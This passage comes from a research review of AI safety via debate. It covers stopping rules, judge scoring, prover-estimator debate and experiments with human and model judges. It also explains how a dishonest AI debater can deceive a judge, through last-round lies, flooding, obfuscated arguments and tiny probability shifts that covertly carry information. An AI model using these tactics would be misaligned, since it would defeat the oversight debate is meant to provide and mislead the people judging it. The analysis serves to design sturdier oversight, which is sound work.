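before the penalty. If it exaggerates and reports 95%, it expects −0.924. The penalty doesn't change this, because it depends only on the number of rounds.

The expected score also measures the judge's uncertainty, which is 0.722 bits at 80% confidence. Another round carries a penalty of 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to reduce that uncertainty to below 0.672 bits, almost exactly the uncertainty of a judge who is 82.4% sure. The table gives the break-even point for other starting confidence levels.

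| Judge's probability for the answer it prefers | Expected score before the penalty | Probability that would repay one more round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.000 | 63% |
| 80% | −0.722 | 82.4% |
| 90% | −0.469 | 91.5% |
| 95% | −0.286 | 96.1% |

Once a judge is more than about 99.4% confident, another round can't raise their expected score after the penalty, even if it settles the question. Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 by similar reasoning. They noted that a judge at 90% gains by continuing if their confidence rises by two percentage points, and they thought this would keep judges going until they were very sure or had nothing more to learn.

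That reasoning overstates the value of another round. A well-calibrated judge at 80% can't expect the next round to bring it to 82.4%, because then it should already be reporting 82.4%. It can only expect to move up in some cases and down in others. A round that is equally likely to take the judge to 90% or to 70% reduces uncertainty by 0.047 bits on average, slightly less than the penalty for continuing. At 90%, the round has to move the judge about 7.5 points in either direction to make up for the penalty. Some judges who stopped early may therefore have been responding sensibly to it.

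Each debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final probability for its answer, with no length penalty. With a penalty, a debater who expected to lose could have improved its score by losing faster, for instance by arguing badly.

### When judges stopped

The table shows how long judges let each format run and how much information they gained from it. "Information per round" is the average gain in log₂(p) from the judge's first probability to the last, divided by the number of rounds.

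| Format | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy | Information per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% | 0.09 bits | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% | 0.01 bits | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% | 0.00 bits | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% | 0.01 bits | −1.16 |

Human debates were the only format in which judges gained more than the 0.05 bits deducted per round. In the other three formats, the average judge would have scored higher by stopping at the start and reporting 50%, which scores −1. Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, but the penalty for four rounds is at most 0.2. Without it, human consultancies would still have averaged about −1.04, so overconfident wrong verdicts must have caused much of the shortfall.

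Judges seem to have prolonged consultancies because they weren't getting the information they needed. The debate about the Russian agent and the Cubans took three rounds. In a consultancy on the same question, a dishonest consultant made eleven speeches. The judge asked for summaries, for evidence on the other side, and for the first and last 500 characters of the story. The judge then assigned 60% probability to the wrong answer, remarking that evidence might be hidden.

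Judges of debates sometimes stopped too early. Of the 24 human debates they got wrong, six (25%) ended after a single round, and another two (8%) ended as soon as the judge changed sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's new reasoning. Among the consultancies that judges got wrong, the shares were 8% and 4%. If one more round had corrected the judge's verdict in all eight debates, debate accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since some judges would have stayed wrong.

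In one of these debates, the debaters argued over whether a superhuman named Robert feels anything about killing his creator. The honest debater quoted the opening scene, in which a tear runs down Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted Robert's claim that he doesn't understand hate, fear, joy or love. The judge complained that the honest debater relied on information from early in the story, gave the wrong answer a 70% probability, and stopped the debate because a follow-up seemed unlikely. But the story opens with the killing and then goes back in time, so the tear comes after the speech that the dishonest debater quoted. The honest debater could have pointed this out in a second round.

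Overconfidence probably contributed. Judges who were at least 95% sure at the end of a human debate were right 88% of the time. A judge who reports 95% expects an average score of −0.286, but will average −0.584 if they are right only 88% of the time. Such a judge underestimates how much they still have to learn, and therefore the value of another round.

As a remedy, Michael and colleagues propose requiring one more round after the first and whenever the judge changes sides. This would let both debaters address the reasoning behind the verdict, but experimenters would also need to set a maximum length in case a judge kept changing sides. Raising the reward for a correct verdict might also work.

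Letting the debaters decide when to stop worked worse. In pilot debates without judge comments, the debaters took turns until both agreed to finish. They sometimes kept arguing the same points because they didn't know whether they had answered them well enough for the judge. They often finished too early because the honest debater, who had read the story, overestimated how convincing the case was to someone who hadn't.

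### The last round

A debater who knows which round is the last can make a false claim in it without risking a reply. Both debaters can do this if the final round is simultaneous, but only the second speaker can if it is sequential. The judge can't treat the opponent's silence about such a claim as a sign that it is true, since the opponent had no turn to object.

In the earlier example of a false claim in training, lying benefited the debater only if the opponent exposed the claim less than 40% of the time. That assumed the opponent would get another turn. If c is the chance of another round and q is the chance that the opponent would expose the claim in it, lying benefits the debater whenever c × q is below 0.4. In a fixed-length debate, c is 1 until the last round, so the 40% threshold still applies. In the last round c is 0, so lying always benefits the debater.

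When the judge decides when to stop, c, the chance of another round, is between 0 and 1. If judges were equally likely to stop after every round, an average of 2.7 rounds would imply that c was about 0.63. The opponent would then have to expose a false claim about 64% of the time to deter it. With an open ending, debaters have no final turn in which they know they can lie safely, but lying in earlier rounds is less risky than it would be if the debate were certain to continue. The debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment also saw the judge's probabilities after each round, so they could often guess when the end was near.

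Michael and colleagues still recommend that debates should always be able to continue, including when researchers train AI debaters. Debaters would have to argue as if the opponent might reply, which should make their claims more reliable. The judge would never have to settle on a new answer before hearing objections to it.

None of these studies tested the open ending by itself. An experiment could tell half the debaters that round three is the last and the other half that the debate may go on, then stop every debate after three rounds. Any difference in how often debaters lied in the third round would come from what they expected.

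Experimenters could also deal with the problem while keeping the length fixed. Many competitive debating formats bar new arguments from the final speeches, and a judge could enforce the same rule. That might be hard in a hidden-passage debate, though, because a judge who can't see the story may not be able to tell a new claim from a reworded old one.

### The case for a fixed length

Khan and colleagues set the number of rounds in advance partly because the judges in Michael and colleagues' study had stopped too early. Fixing the rounds also let them hold debate and consultancy to the same maximum transcript length.

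Debate and consultancy are harder to compare when the judge chooses when to stop. Michael and colleagues gave debaters and consultants equal space per round, but judges let human consultancies run for almost one and a half times as many rounds as debates. Debate did better despite being shorter, so extra text can't explain its advantage. If consultancy had done better, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of the format from the effect of its length.

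Fixed-length debates are also easier to run. Researchers can generate a transcript once and show it to many judges, as Khan and colleagues did with people and several language models. When the judge decides the length, each transcript depends on one judge's choices, and the debaters have to wait for that judge after every round. Michael and colleagues set aside weekly times for debaters to work so that these exchanges wouldn't drag on.

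Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether or not they could comment between rounds, which suggests that judges lose little by reading a finished debate. But neither group could decide when to stop, so the results don't show whether that would help. For checkable tasks such as programming, a shorter fixed format may be enough, since Elasky and colleagues recommend an answer, one critique and a verdict.

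An experimenter who fixes the length can still use the judge's confidence afterwards. When Khan and colleagues excluded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. Since overall accuracy was about 88%, judges must have been right on roughly 77% of the rest. An experimenter could run three rounds on every question and add rounds only where the judge was still unsure, though none of these studies tried this.

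### Why length and accuracy can mislead

When judges decide how long a debate runs, researchers can't learn the effect of length by comparing short debates with long ones. Judges tend to continue when a question is hard, so the long debates are more often about hard questions.

Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On the easy ones, judges are 95% accurate after two rounds and stop. On the hard ones, they are 55% accurate after two rounds, continue to five, and finish at 70%. The extra rounds add 15 points on the hard questions, and overall accuracy is 82.5%, compared with 75% if every debate had stopped after two rounds. But someone comparing only the short debates (95%) with the long ones (70%) could wrongly conclude that the extra rounds lowered accuracy by 25 points.

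Hasty judges skew the comparison the other way. If they stop after one round and make mistakes, short debates look worse than they would with careful judges. Judges in Michael and colleagues' study varied in skill. The best two together judged 36 human debates and got all of them right, while the average accuracy was 84%.

The same caution applies to comparisons between debaters. AI debates were longer than human debates (3.8 rounds against 2.7) and less accurate (78% against 84%). But the GPT-4 debaters offered few new quotes, and judges said in feedback sessions that it was hard to get more from them. Poor evidence could have caused both the extra rounds and the extra mistakes.

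To measure the effect of length, researchers can assign it at random or have judges assess the same debate after different numbers of turns. *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (2026) used the second method, with one AI judge scoring 20 debates after four, six and eight turns. Average quality was already about 8.2 out of 10 after four turns, and the later gains were indistinguishable from zero. The researchers say the test doesn't validate an early-stopping rule, because it covered few debates and the scores were too close to the maximum to rise much. The test also measured the quality of the arguments rather than whether the judge picks a correct answer.

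### Automatic stopping rules

Researchers have also built rules that end a debate between language models automatically. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes an early version called adaptive break, which is meant to end the debate when accuracy is highest. Most of the recent tests use cooperative debates, which usually end in a vote and have no assigned dishonest side. These tests can show whether a rule saves computation, but not whether a dishonest debater could exploit it.

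*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive stopping with eight copies of GPT-4o-mini. In each round after the first, every copy read the answers of two others chosen at random. The results below are averages over five sets of questions.

| When the debate stops | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 rounds | 77.3% | 12,400 |
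| When the majority answer is stable | 76.1% | 13,800 |
| When the majority is stable and there is little disagreement | 77.2% | 18,600 |
| After 14 rounds | 76.9% | 57,400 |

Stopping after three rounds used the fewest tokens and was at least as accurate as the other rules, though the accuracy differences are too small to rank them. Both adaptive rules required the majority answer to hold through two successive rounds, so neither could stop before round three or use far fewer tokens than the fixed limit. The comparison therefore tests only whether it helps to continue when the models still disagree. On the hardest set, graduate-level science questions, the rule that took account of disagreement used twice as many tokens as the three-round limit and gained less than one percentage point in accuracy.

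Wang and colleagues also took complete 14-round debates and checked what the answer would have been after round three. Both results come from the same debates, so the comparison isn't skewed by hard questions running longer. Averaged over three sets of questions, the round-three answer was more accurate than the final one for three of the four models they tested. The exception was GPT-4.1, whose accuracy on school mathematics was 91.3% after three rounds and 96.0% after fourteen.

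A rule can stop much earlier if it can recognise agreement that is likely to be right. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used a statistical test that Abraham Wald devised for deciding when to stop collecting data. After each round, an AI judge gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how closely the models agree, and the rule adds to a running total:

total = sum over rounds of ln(f₁(s) / f₀(s))

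Here f₁(s) is the likelihood of score s if the models have usefully converged, and f₀(s) is its likelihood if they haven't. Morandi estimated both from sample debates. With a target error rate of 5% in each direction, the debate stops when the total rises above 2.94 or falls below −2.94, or after eight rounds. In one of Morandi's worked examples, a score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate immediately, while a score near 0.55 adds almost nothing.

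GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 200 school mathematics problems under this rule. They stopped after an average of 1.01 rounds and were 97.0% accurate, compared with 99.0% for a fixed five rounds, but they used 3.7 times fewer model calls. The rule used about four calls per problem, enough for three answers and one agreement score, so on nearly every problem they saved calls by skipping the debate.

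On 200 multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the agreement score was no higher when the models agreed on a correct answer than when they agreed on a wrong one. The total therefore barely moved, and the stopping rule let 99.5% of the debates run to the limit of eight rounds. Accuracy was 94.2%, compared with 93.8% for five rounds, at 2.1 times the cost. Morandi takes this as a warning that the agreement score is uninformative on such questions.

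*Meta-Moderator* (2026) offers better evidence that adaptive stopping can improve accuracy. Its researchers trained a model to decide after each round whether to continue and to give the final answer when the debate ended. They then kept this model for the final answer but fixed the debates at three rounds. With Llama-3.1-8B debaters, accuracy was lower on all five sets of questions:

| Questions | Moderator chooses when to stop | Fixed at 3 rounds |
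|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.8% | 81.8% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 27.7% | 24.1% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.2% | 63.6% |

The average difference is 5.4 points. But the moderator learned to answer and to choose the length together, so it may answer worse when it doesn't choose the length. Adaptive stopping with a simple majority vote at the end did about as well as the fixed three rounds with the trained moderator.

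The signal used to decide when to stop also matters. In *TUMIX* (2025), several agents with different tools refine their answers over successive rounds, and after two compulsory rounds a language model decides whether to stop. This gave nearly the same performance at 49% of the cost, while rules based on a stable majority or on the model's confidence did worse. The two-round minimum resembles the extra round that Michael and colleagues proposed for human judges.

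Carro and colleagues' results show why an AI judge's confidence is a poor guide to when a debate should stop. In groups of one person and two AI judges, the AI judges' average confidence stayed between 84 and 89 out of 100 before the debate, after it and after the group discussion, although their accuracy changed. The AI judges that started with a false belief were right in fewer than one in three cases. Under Michael and colleagues' scoring rule, a judge that is 85% confident would average −0.61 if it were right 85% of the time, but about −1.9 if it were right only a third of the time. A rule that ended the debate at 80% confidence would have stopped many of these judges before they read any of the debate. The people in the same groups became more confident as they became more accurate.

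## How length limits affect hidden errors

A debate may end with some false claims unexposed. Sometimes the honest debater knows a claim is false but has no room left to refute it, and more rounds or words might help. At other times it knows the opponent's argument contains a mistake but can't find it, and extra length helps much less. Most of what we know about hidden errors comes from theory rather than experiments.

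### Settling a long argument with a short debate

In their original proposal for debate, Irving and colleagues argue that a debate can be much shorter than the argument it settles, because the debaters only need to discuss the part they disagree about. Suppose one debater, Alice, announces the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and her opponent, Bob, thinks it is wrong. Alice states the result she had after step 512. If her final result is wrong, she made a mistake in the first half or the second, and Bob says which. Alice then gives the result at the middle of that half, and they continue in the same way. Each round halves the part in dispute:

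steps still in dispute = 1,024 / 2^rounds

If each round halves the disputed part of a 1,024-step calculation, 128 steps remain after three rounds and only one remains after ten, which the judge can check. A calculation of about a million steps would take only 20 rounds.

Longer turns can replace some rounds. If Alice states more intermediate results at once, Bob can choose a smaller part to dispute. The table lists the options for 1,024 steps.

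| Parts Alice makes per round | Rounds needed | Results she states per round | Results she states in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 32 | 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

Debates with many short turns need the least text. With three rounds, as Khan and colleagues used, Alice would have to make 11 parts and state ten results in each turn.

Irving and colleagues also give an example of why stopping a debate early is risky. Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would choose Bali after two statements, Alaska after three, and Bali again after four. Irving and colleagues therefore want the debate to end when a debater gives up hope of changing the judge's mind, even if the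 judge felt ready to decide earlier. To keep the debate to a single line of argument, they also want a debater who switches to a new suggestion, such as Hawaii, to lose.

More rounds also let a debate settle harder questions. Irving and colleagues show this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Without a debate, the judge can answer only what it can work out alone. With one statement, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. With two statements, a proposal and a reply, it can judge whether the proposal survives the best objection. Each further statement probably lets the judge answer harder questions, though nobody has proved this. If the number of statements can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable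 amount of memory, however long it took. One example is working out perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. They assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows its procedure without mistakes.

A short debate can cover a long argument only if the debaters can make claims about whole sections of it. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analyse a simpler game in which each debater can reveal only one fact per turn. They prove that N rounds are enough if the answer depends on at most N facts, because the honest debater can reveal all of them alone.

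With fewer rounds, the judge may learn nothing about the answer. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of five switches are on, and each switch is equally likely to be on or off. Until the judge has seen all five, the chance of an odd number stays at 50%. The honest debater can reveal one switch per round while the dishonest debater spends its turns on irrelevant facts, so the judge can answer after five rounds but is still at 50% after three. In this game, doubling the number of relevant facts can double the number of rounds needed, while doubling the length of Alice's calculation adds only one round.

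### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, distinguish the length of a transcript from the amount the judge has to read. They define Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must look up, in the question and the transcript together, to reach the correct verdict. The transcript can be any length. Their main method, cross-examination, works as follows:

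1. Alice writes out the result of every step in the calculation.
2. Bob names one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs, or accepts the whole calculation.
3. The judge reads which step Bob named, then looks up Alice's result for it and the two inputs.

If every step is a simple operation on two bits, this requires at most

bits read = log₂(number of steps) + 3

which is 13 bits for 1,024 steps and 23 for about a million. Alice writes as much as she would without an opponent, but the judge reads almost none of it.

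Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a number of look-ups proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently settle. They say a question a million bits long needs only around 20 look-ups, however complex the problem is, but 20 is roughly the minimum for a question in which every bit matters. If checking the debate takes a trillion steps, their formula guarantees only that 43 look-ups are enough, which is still a tiny fraction of the transcript.

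Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that debaters can leave out any round the judge could never consult, without changing which side can win. A judge who looks up 13 bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, can reach at most 2¹³ = 8,192 different places, so extra length eventually becomes useless.

In principle, an experimenter could allow very long turns without taking up much of the judge's time. In the debate experiments with human judges, however, the judge had the whole transcript to read, and nobody pointed to a single step that would decide the verdict. The theory also assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power and can always find Alice's mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need so little reading, and what happens when the debaters' abilities are limited.

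### Arguments with a mistake that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which human debaters, who knew more physics than the judge, could not always find the mistake in an argument. Barnes and Christiano selected judges who had answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. In their structured format, each debater divided their answer into smaller claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with one disputed claim.

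Barnes and Christiano changed the rules whenever they found a new dishonest tactic. In one, the dishonest debater returned to the same question whenever they could choose the topic, so the debate never reached a claim simple enough to judge. In response, they deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next topic, and the debate ended when neither debater would accept the deduction. Michael and colleagues later deducted points from the judge for extra rounds instead.

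They found no such remedy for obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can say which step is at fault. Barnes and Christiano explain how to construct one in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks another claim, A, that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither debater can settle. She then makes two claims:

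- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, Alice's first claim is wrong. If A is true, her claim "if A, then F" is wrong, because F is false. Bob can be certain that exactly one of the two claims is false, but he can't tell which. Alice can split each claim again in a similar way, and the new set will still contain exactly one false claim. After ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 claims, and Bob has a one in 1,024 chance of guessing the false one.

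Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a very large number used as a challenge in cryptography. A quick test proves that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A debater who denies that the number has any prime factors can pick a value X and claim that none lie below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to be sure which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest proof looks so different, but they believe that someone could construct convincing obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including ones about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

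This is evidence that skilled people can construct such arguments, but Barnes and Christiano report no win rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes. They also say that obfuscation is less clearly useful in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater can be vague, change the subject or misinterpret the opponent.

### Why extra rounds and words don't expose the mistake

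The halving method stops working when Bob has to guess. Suppose Alice's calculation has 1,024 steps and one mistake, and Bob chooses a half at random each round. The chance that the disputed part still contains the mistake is

1 / 2^rounds

After three rounds, the judge has to check 128 steps, with a one in eight chance that the mistake is among them. After ten rounds, the judge checks a single step, with a one in 1,024 chance that it contains the mistake. Either way, the judge checks an average of 1,024 steps for each mistake found. Extra rounds leave the judge fewer steps to check in each debate but make the debate less likely to expose the mistake.

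Higher word limits don't solve the problem either. Alice can use the extra space to add steps. Bob can use it to give his own argument for the correct answer, but Alice can reply that his argument must contain a mistake she can't find. The judge then sees two long arguments, each with an opponent who claims it contains a mistake.

The judge can't reject every argument that is too long to check, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano sketched two honest arguments and had written about 30 claims for each before they were halfway through. The judge would often have to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano consider unrealistic. Suppose a judge is 99% sure of each claim, the conclusion needs all of them, and the chances of error are independent. Then the judge's confidence in the conclusion is 0.99³⁰, or about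 74%, with 30 claims and about 55% with 60, so an honest debater who spells out more of a long argument makes this judge less certain.

Extra length can still help if the whole argument is short enough to write out and check, or if the conclusion would survive a few mistakes. For example, if a 1,024-step argument reaches a false conclusion only when at least 100 steps are wrong, seven random checks have about an even chance of finding a mistake. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may verify arguments too large for a person to understand unaided, but only if the arguments are small compared with the computation used in training.

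### Prover-estimator debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses the limits on the honest debater's computing power by making that debater write more. In its protocols, an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses vastly more, but the debaters have to write out a complete argument that a person could judge. For a change to a computer program, this means documentation thorough enough to answer any plausible objection in advance.

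Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a method that avoids writing everything out. Alice is the prover, who has to support an answer, and Bob is the estimator, who only has to say how likely her claims are:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice divides her argument into a few subclaims.
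3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for that subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns a reward for correctly saying whether Bob's probability for a claim is too high or too low, with a larger reward for a larger error. Before the last round, the protocol checks Bob's probability against the probabilities he then gives for the claim's subclaims. In the last round, it checks his probability against the human's judgment.

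Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. If a person then checks it, she gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average reward is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If all ten subclaims are true, the same bet earns her 0.1 every time. The judge may see no difference in a single debate, because most subclaims in the obfuscated argument are also true, but the honest prover earns more over many debates. Bob no longer needs to find the mistake, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can find suitable probabilities with little more computation than Alice uses.

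Under this guarantee, the bound on Bob's computation grows quickly with the number of subclaims Alice makes per turn. The bound includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, so going from two subclaims to five makes this factor 1,280 times larger. Answering one long turn with many subclaims could therefore take much more computation than answering several short ones.

The method also works only if the conclusion doesn't depend too precisely on each subclaim. Suppose again that all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all of them. Bob can say that exactly one is false but that he doesn't know which. His probability for each subclaim is then only 10 percentage points too low, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion, and Alice can catch only the small errors on the subclaims.

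Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such cases with a stability assumption. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of differing from the truth, the chance that this changes the conclusion must be no more than

ρ × ε

for a fixed number ρ, which measures how fragile the argument is. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. To remove the majority, someone would have to overturn a quarter of the supportive studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

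An honest prover with a stable argument can expect a reward of at least

1 / ρ^(d+1)

where d is the number of times Alice divides a claim. With a ρ of 4, this is 1/16 after one division, 1/256 after three and 1/4,096 after five. The guarantee therefore shrinks with every added round, and training needs more debates to detect that honesty pays.

The guarantee offers little for a calculation in which every step matters. Dividing the calculation into halves gives a ρ of 2, and reaching one step out of 1,024 takes ten divisions, so the guaranteed reward is only 1/2,048. That is no better than having Bob guess where the mistake is. Prover-estimator debate has an advantage when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, as when many separate pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical proofs with software and using prover-estimator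 debate for less precise claims.

Only the honest prover's reward depends on stability. If an argument is unstable, Bob can still defeat a dishonest prover on average, but an honest prover may also lose. The method would then reject some correct answers rather than accept wrong ones.

The theorem concerns average rewards, so it doesn't guarantee the right verdict in each debate. An earlier version defined stability incorrectly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition in the July 2026 version. They make recommendations for experiments with language models but don't report any experiments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a review of safety research published in the same year as the first version, still lists obfuscated arguments among debate's unsolved problems.

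### Flooding

A dishonest debater can also win with claims that are easy to refute if it makes more of them than its opponent has room to answer. This tactic, called flooding, exploits the length limit because making a false claim often takes fewer words than refuting it.

Suppose both debaters write simultaneously, with a limit of 150 words per turn. A false claim takes 25 words to make and 50 to refute. The dishonest debater makes six false claims every round. The honest debater presents its own case in the first round and refutes three claims in every later round.

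| After round | False claims made | Claims refuted | Claims left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |

After three rounds the dishonest debater has made 18 false claims and the honest debater has answered six, leaving a backlog of 12. Doubling the word limit to 300 doubles the backlog to 24. Adding rounds also makes it worse, by three claims per round at the original limit. If L is the word limit, R the number of rounds, c the words per claim and f the words per refutation, then

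unanswered claims = L × R / c − L × (R − 1) / f

as long as a refutation takes at least as many words as a claim. If both take 25 words, the backlog after any round is just the six claims from that round, which the honest debater hasn't yet had a chance to answer.

A rule against new claims after the first round would clear the backlog. The dishonest debater could make only six false claims, and the honest debater would refute three in the second round and three in the third. Doubling the word limit wouldn't change this, because both sides would write twice as much. The number of rounds needed is

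1 + f / c

so it depends only on how many words a refutation takes compared with a claim. If a refutation took 100 words, the debate would need five rounds. The example assumes that the dishonest debater doesn't contest the refutations. If it did, the honest debater would need more space to defend them.

Requiring evidence can also reduce flooding by making false claims longer. If every claim had to include a 25-word quote, each would take 50 words, the same as a refutation. The dishonest debater could then make nine claims in three rounds, and the honest debater could refute all but the three made in the last round. Letting the judge decide when the debate ends can reduce this problem of last-turn lies.

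Flooding also works only if the judge counts unanswered claims in the dishonest debater's favour. If one proven falsehood lost the debate, the honest debater would need just one refutation, and each extra false claim would give it another easy target. However, an honest debater could then lose over a small slip.

Barnes and Christiano's structured format limits flooding by restricting each round to one disputed claim. The honest debater can pick an obviously false claim and doesn't have to answer the rest. But this doesn't help against an obfuscated argument, where the honest debater doesn't know which claim to pick.

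### Influence without false claims

More rounds may also give a debater more opportunities to influence the judge without lying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a debate in which Alice gives a probability for the result of each step in a calculation and Bob can challenge any probability that is too inaccurate. Because the judge has to allow for small errors, Alice can shift her probabilities slightly in a chosen direction to convey something unrelated to the question.

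Each shift may be too small to affect the verdict, but the information it conveys adds up over the rounds. Holland and colleagues show that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, suppose a coin lands heads either 51% or 49% of the time, and an observer has to say which. After 100 tosses the observer would be right about 58% of the time, but after 10,000 tosses about 98%.

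Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also check groups of consecutive rounds for a persistent bias, which takes more of the judge's effort. Their analysis is mathematical and doesn't test whether language models would do this or whether a human judge would notice the pattern. In an ordinary debate, the closest equivalent to such a bias would be a debater who says only true things but repeatedly chooses facts that support some other belief. A word limit leaves less room for such choices but can't prevent them.

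### Tests with people and models

Michael and colleagues saw little sign of obfuscation in their debates between people. Only one wrong verdict came from a debate that an attentive judge would have found hard to follow. Their set-up also gives a dishonest debater fewer opportunities to obfuscate than Barnes and Christiano's physics problems do. Both debaters could read the whole story, so an honest debater who suspected a false claim could search for the passage that disproved it. An argument about physics can rest on many steps of reasoning that can't be checked against a text.

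Other experiments also used tasks, such as Elasky and colleagues' programming problems, where debaters could point to specific mistakes. The results of these experiments may not apply to arguments whose mistakes the debaters can't find.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing flooding. Language models debated which of two suspects was guilty in each of four detective stories with known solutions. Each debater made three speeches: an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. Debaters could not introduce new evidence in their rebuttals.

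Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four tactics: added length, technical jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to early information. They rewrote the side with the correct answer in some debates and the side with the wrong answer in others. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

Across all four tactics, judges shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Longer arguments had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but no tactic had a statistically significant effect on its own. Only about 80 participants judged debates with each tactic. The longer version also gave an additional reason for the side's conclusion, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of extra words from that of extra claims.

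The design probably overstates how well these tactics would work in a live debate. Liu and colleagues did not change the opponent's speeches, so the opponent never answered the added material. They also asked six language models to judge each rewritten debate, and kept only the debates in which at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. The experiment used only four stories, so the results might also depend on which stories were chosen. But flooding does produce unanswered claims, so the experiment is still some evidence that such claims can influence human judges.

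All the debates had the same number of rounds, so they can't show whether a different length would have helped. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure obfuscation or flooding under different word limits or numbers of rounds. Unanswered claims might partly explain why some weaker model judges did worse in Khan and colleagues' longer debates, but the researchers didn't count them.

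Experimenters could test how length limits affect hidden errors by placing one known mistake in a long argument and telling half of the honest debaters where it is. They could vary the word limit and the number of rounds separately, and record how often debaters named the mistake and how often judges accepted the objection. If extra length helped only the debaters who knew the location, the difficulty for the others would be finding the mistake. If it helped neither group, the judges might be failing to recognise a correct objection. A second version with many easily refuted claims would show how quickly unanswered claims accumulate and whether they influence judges.
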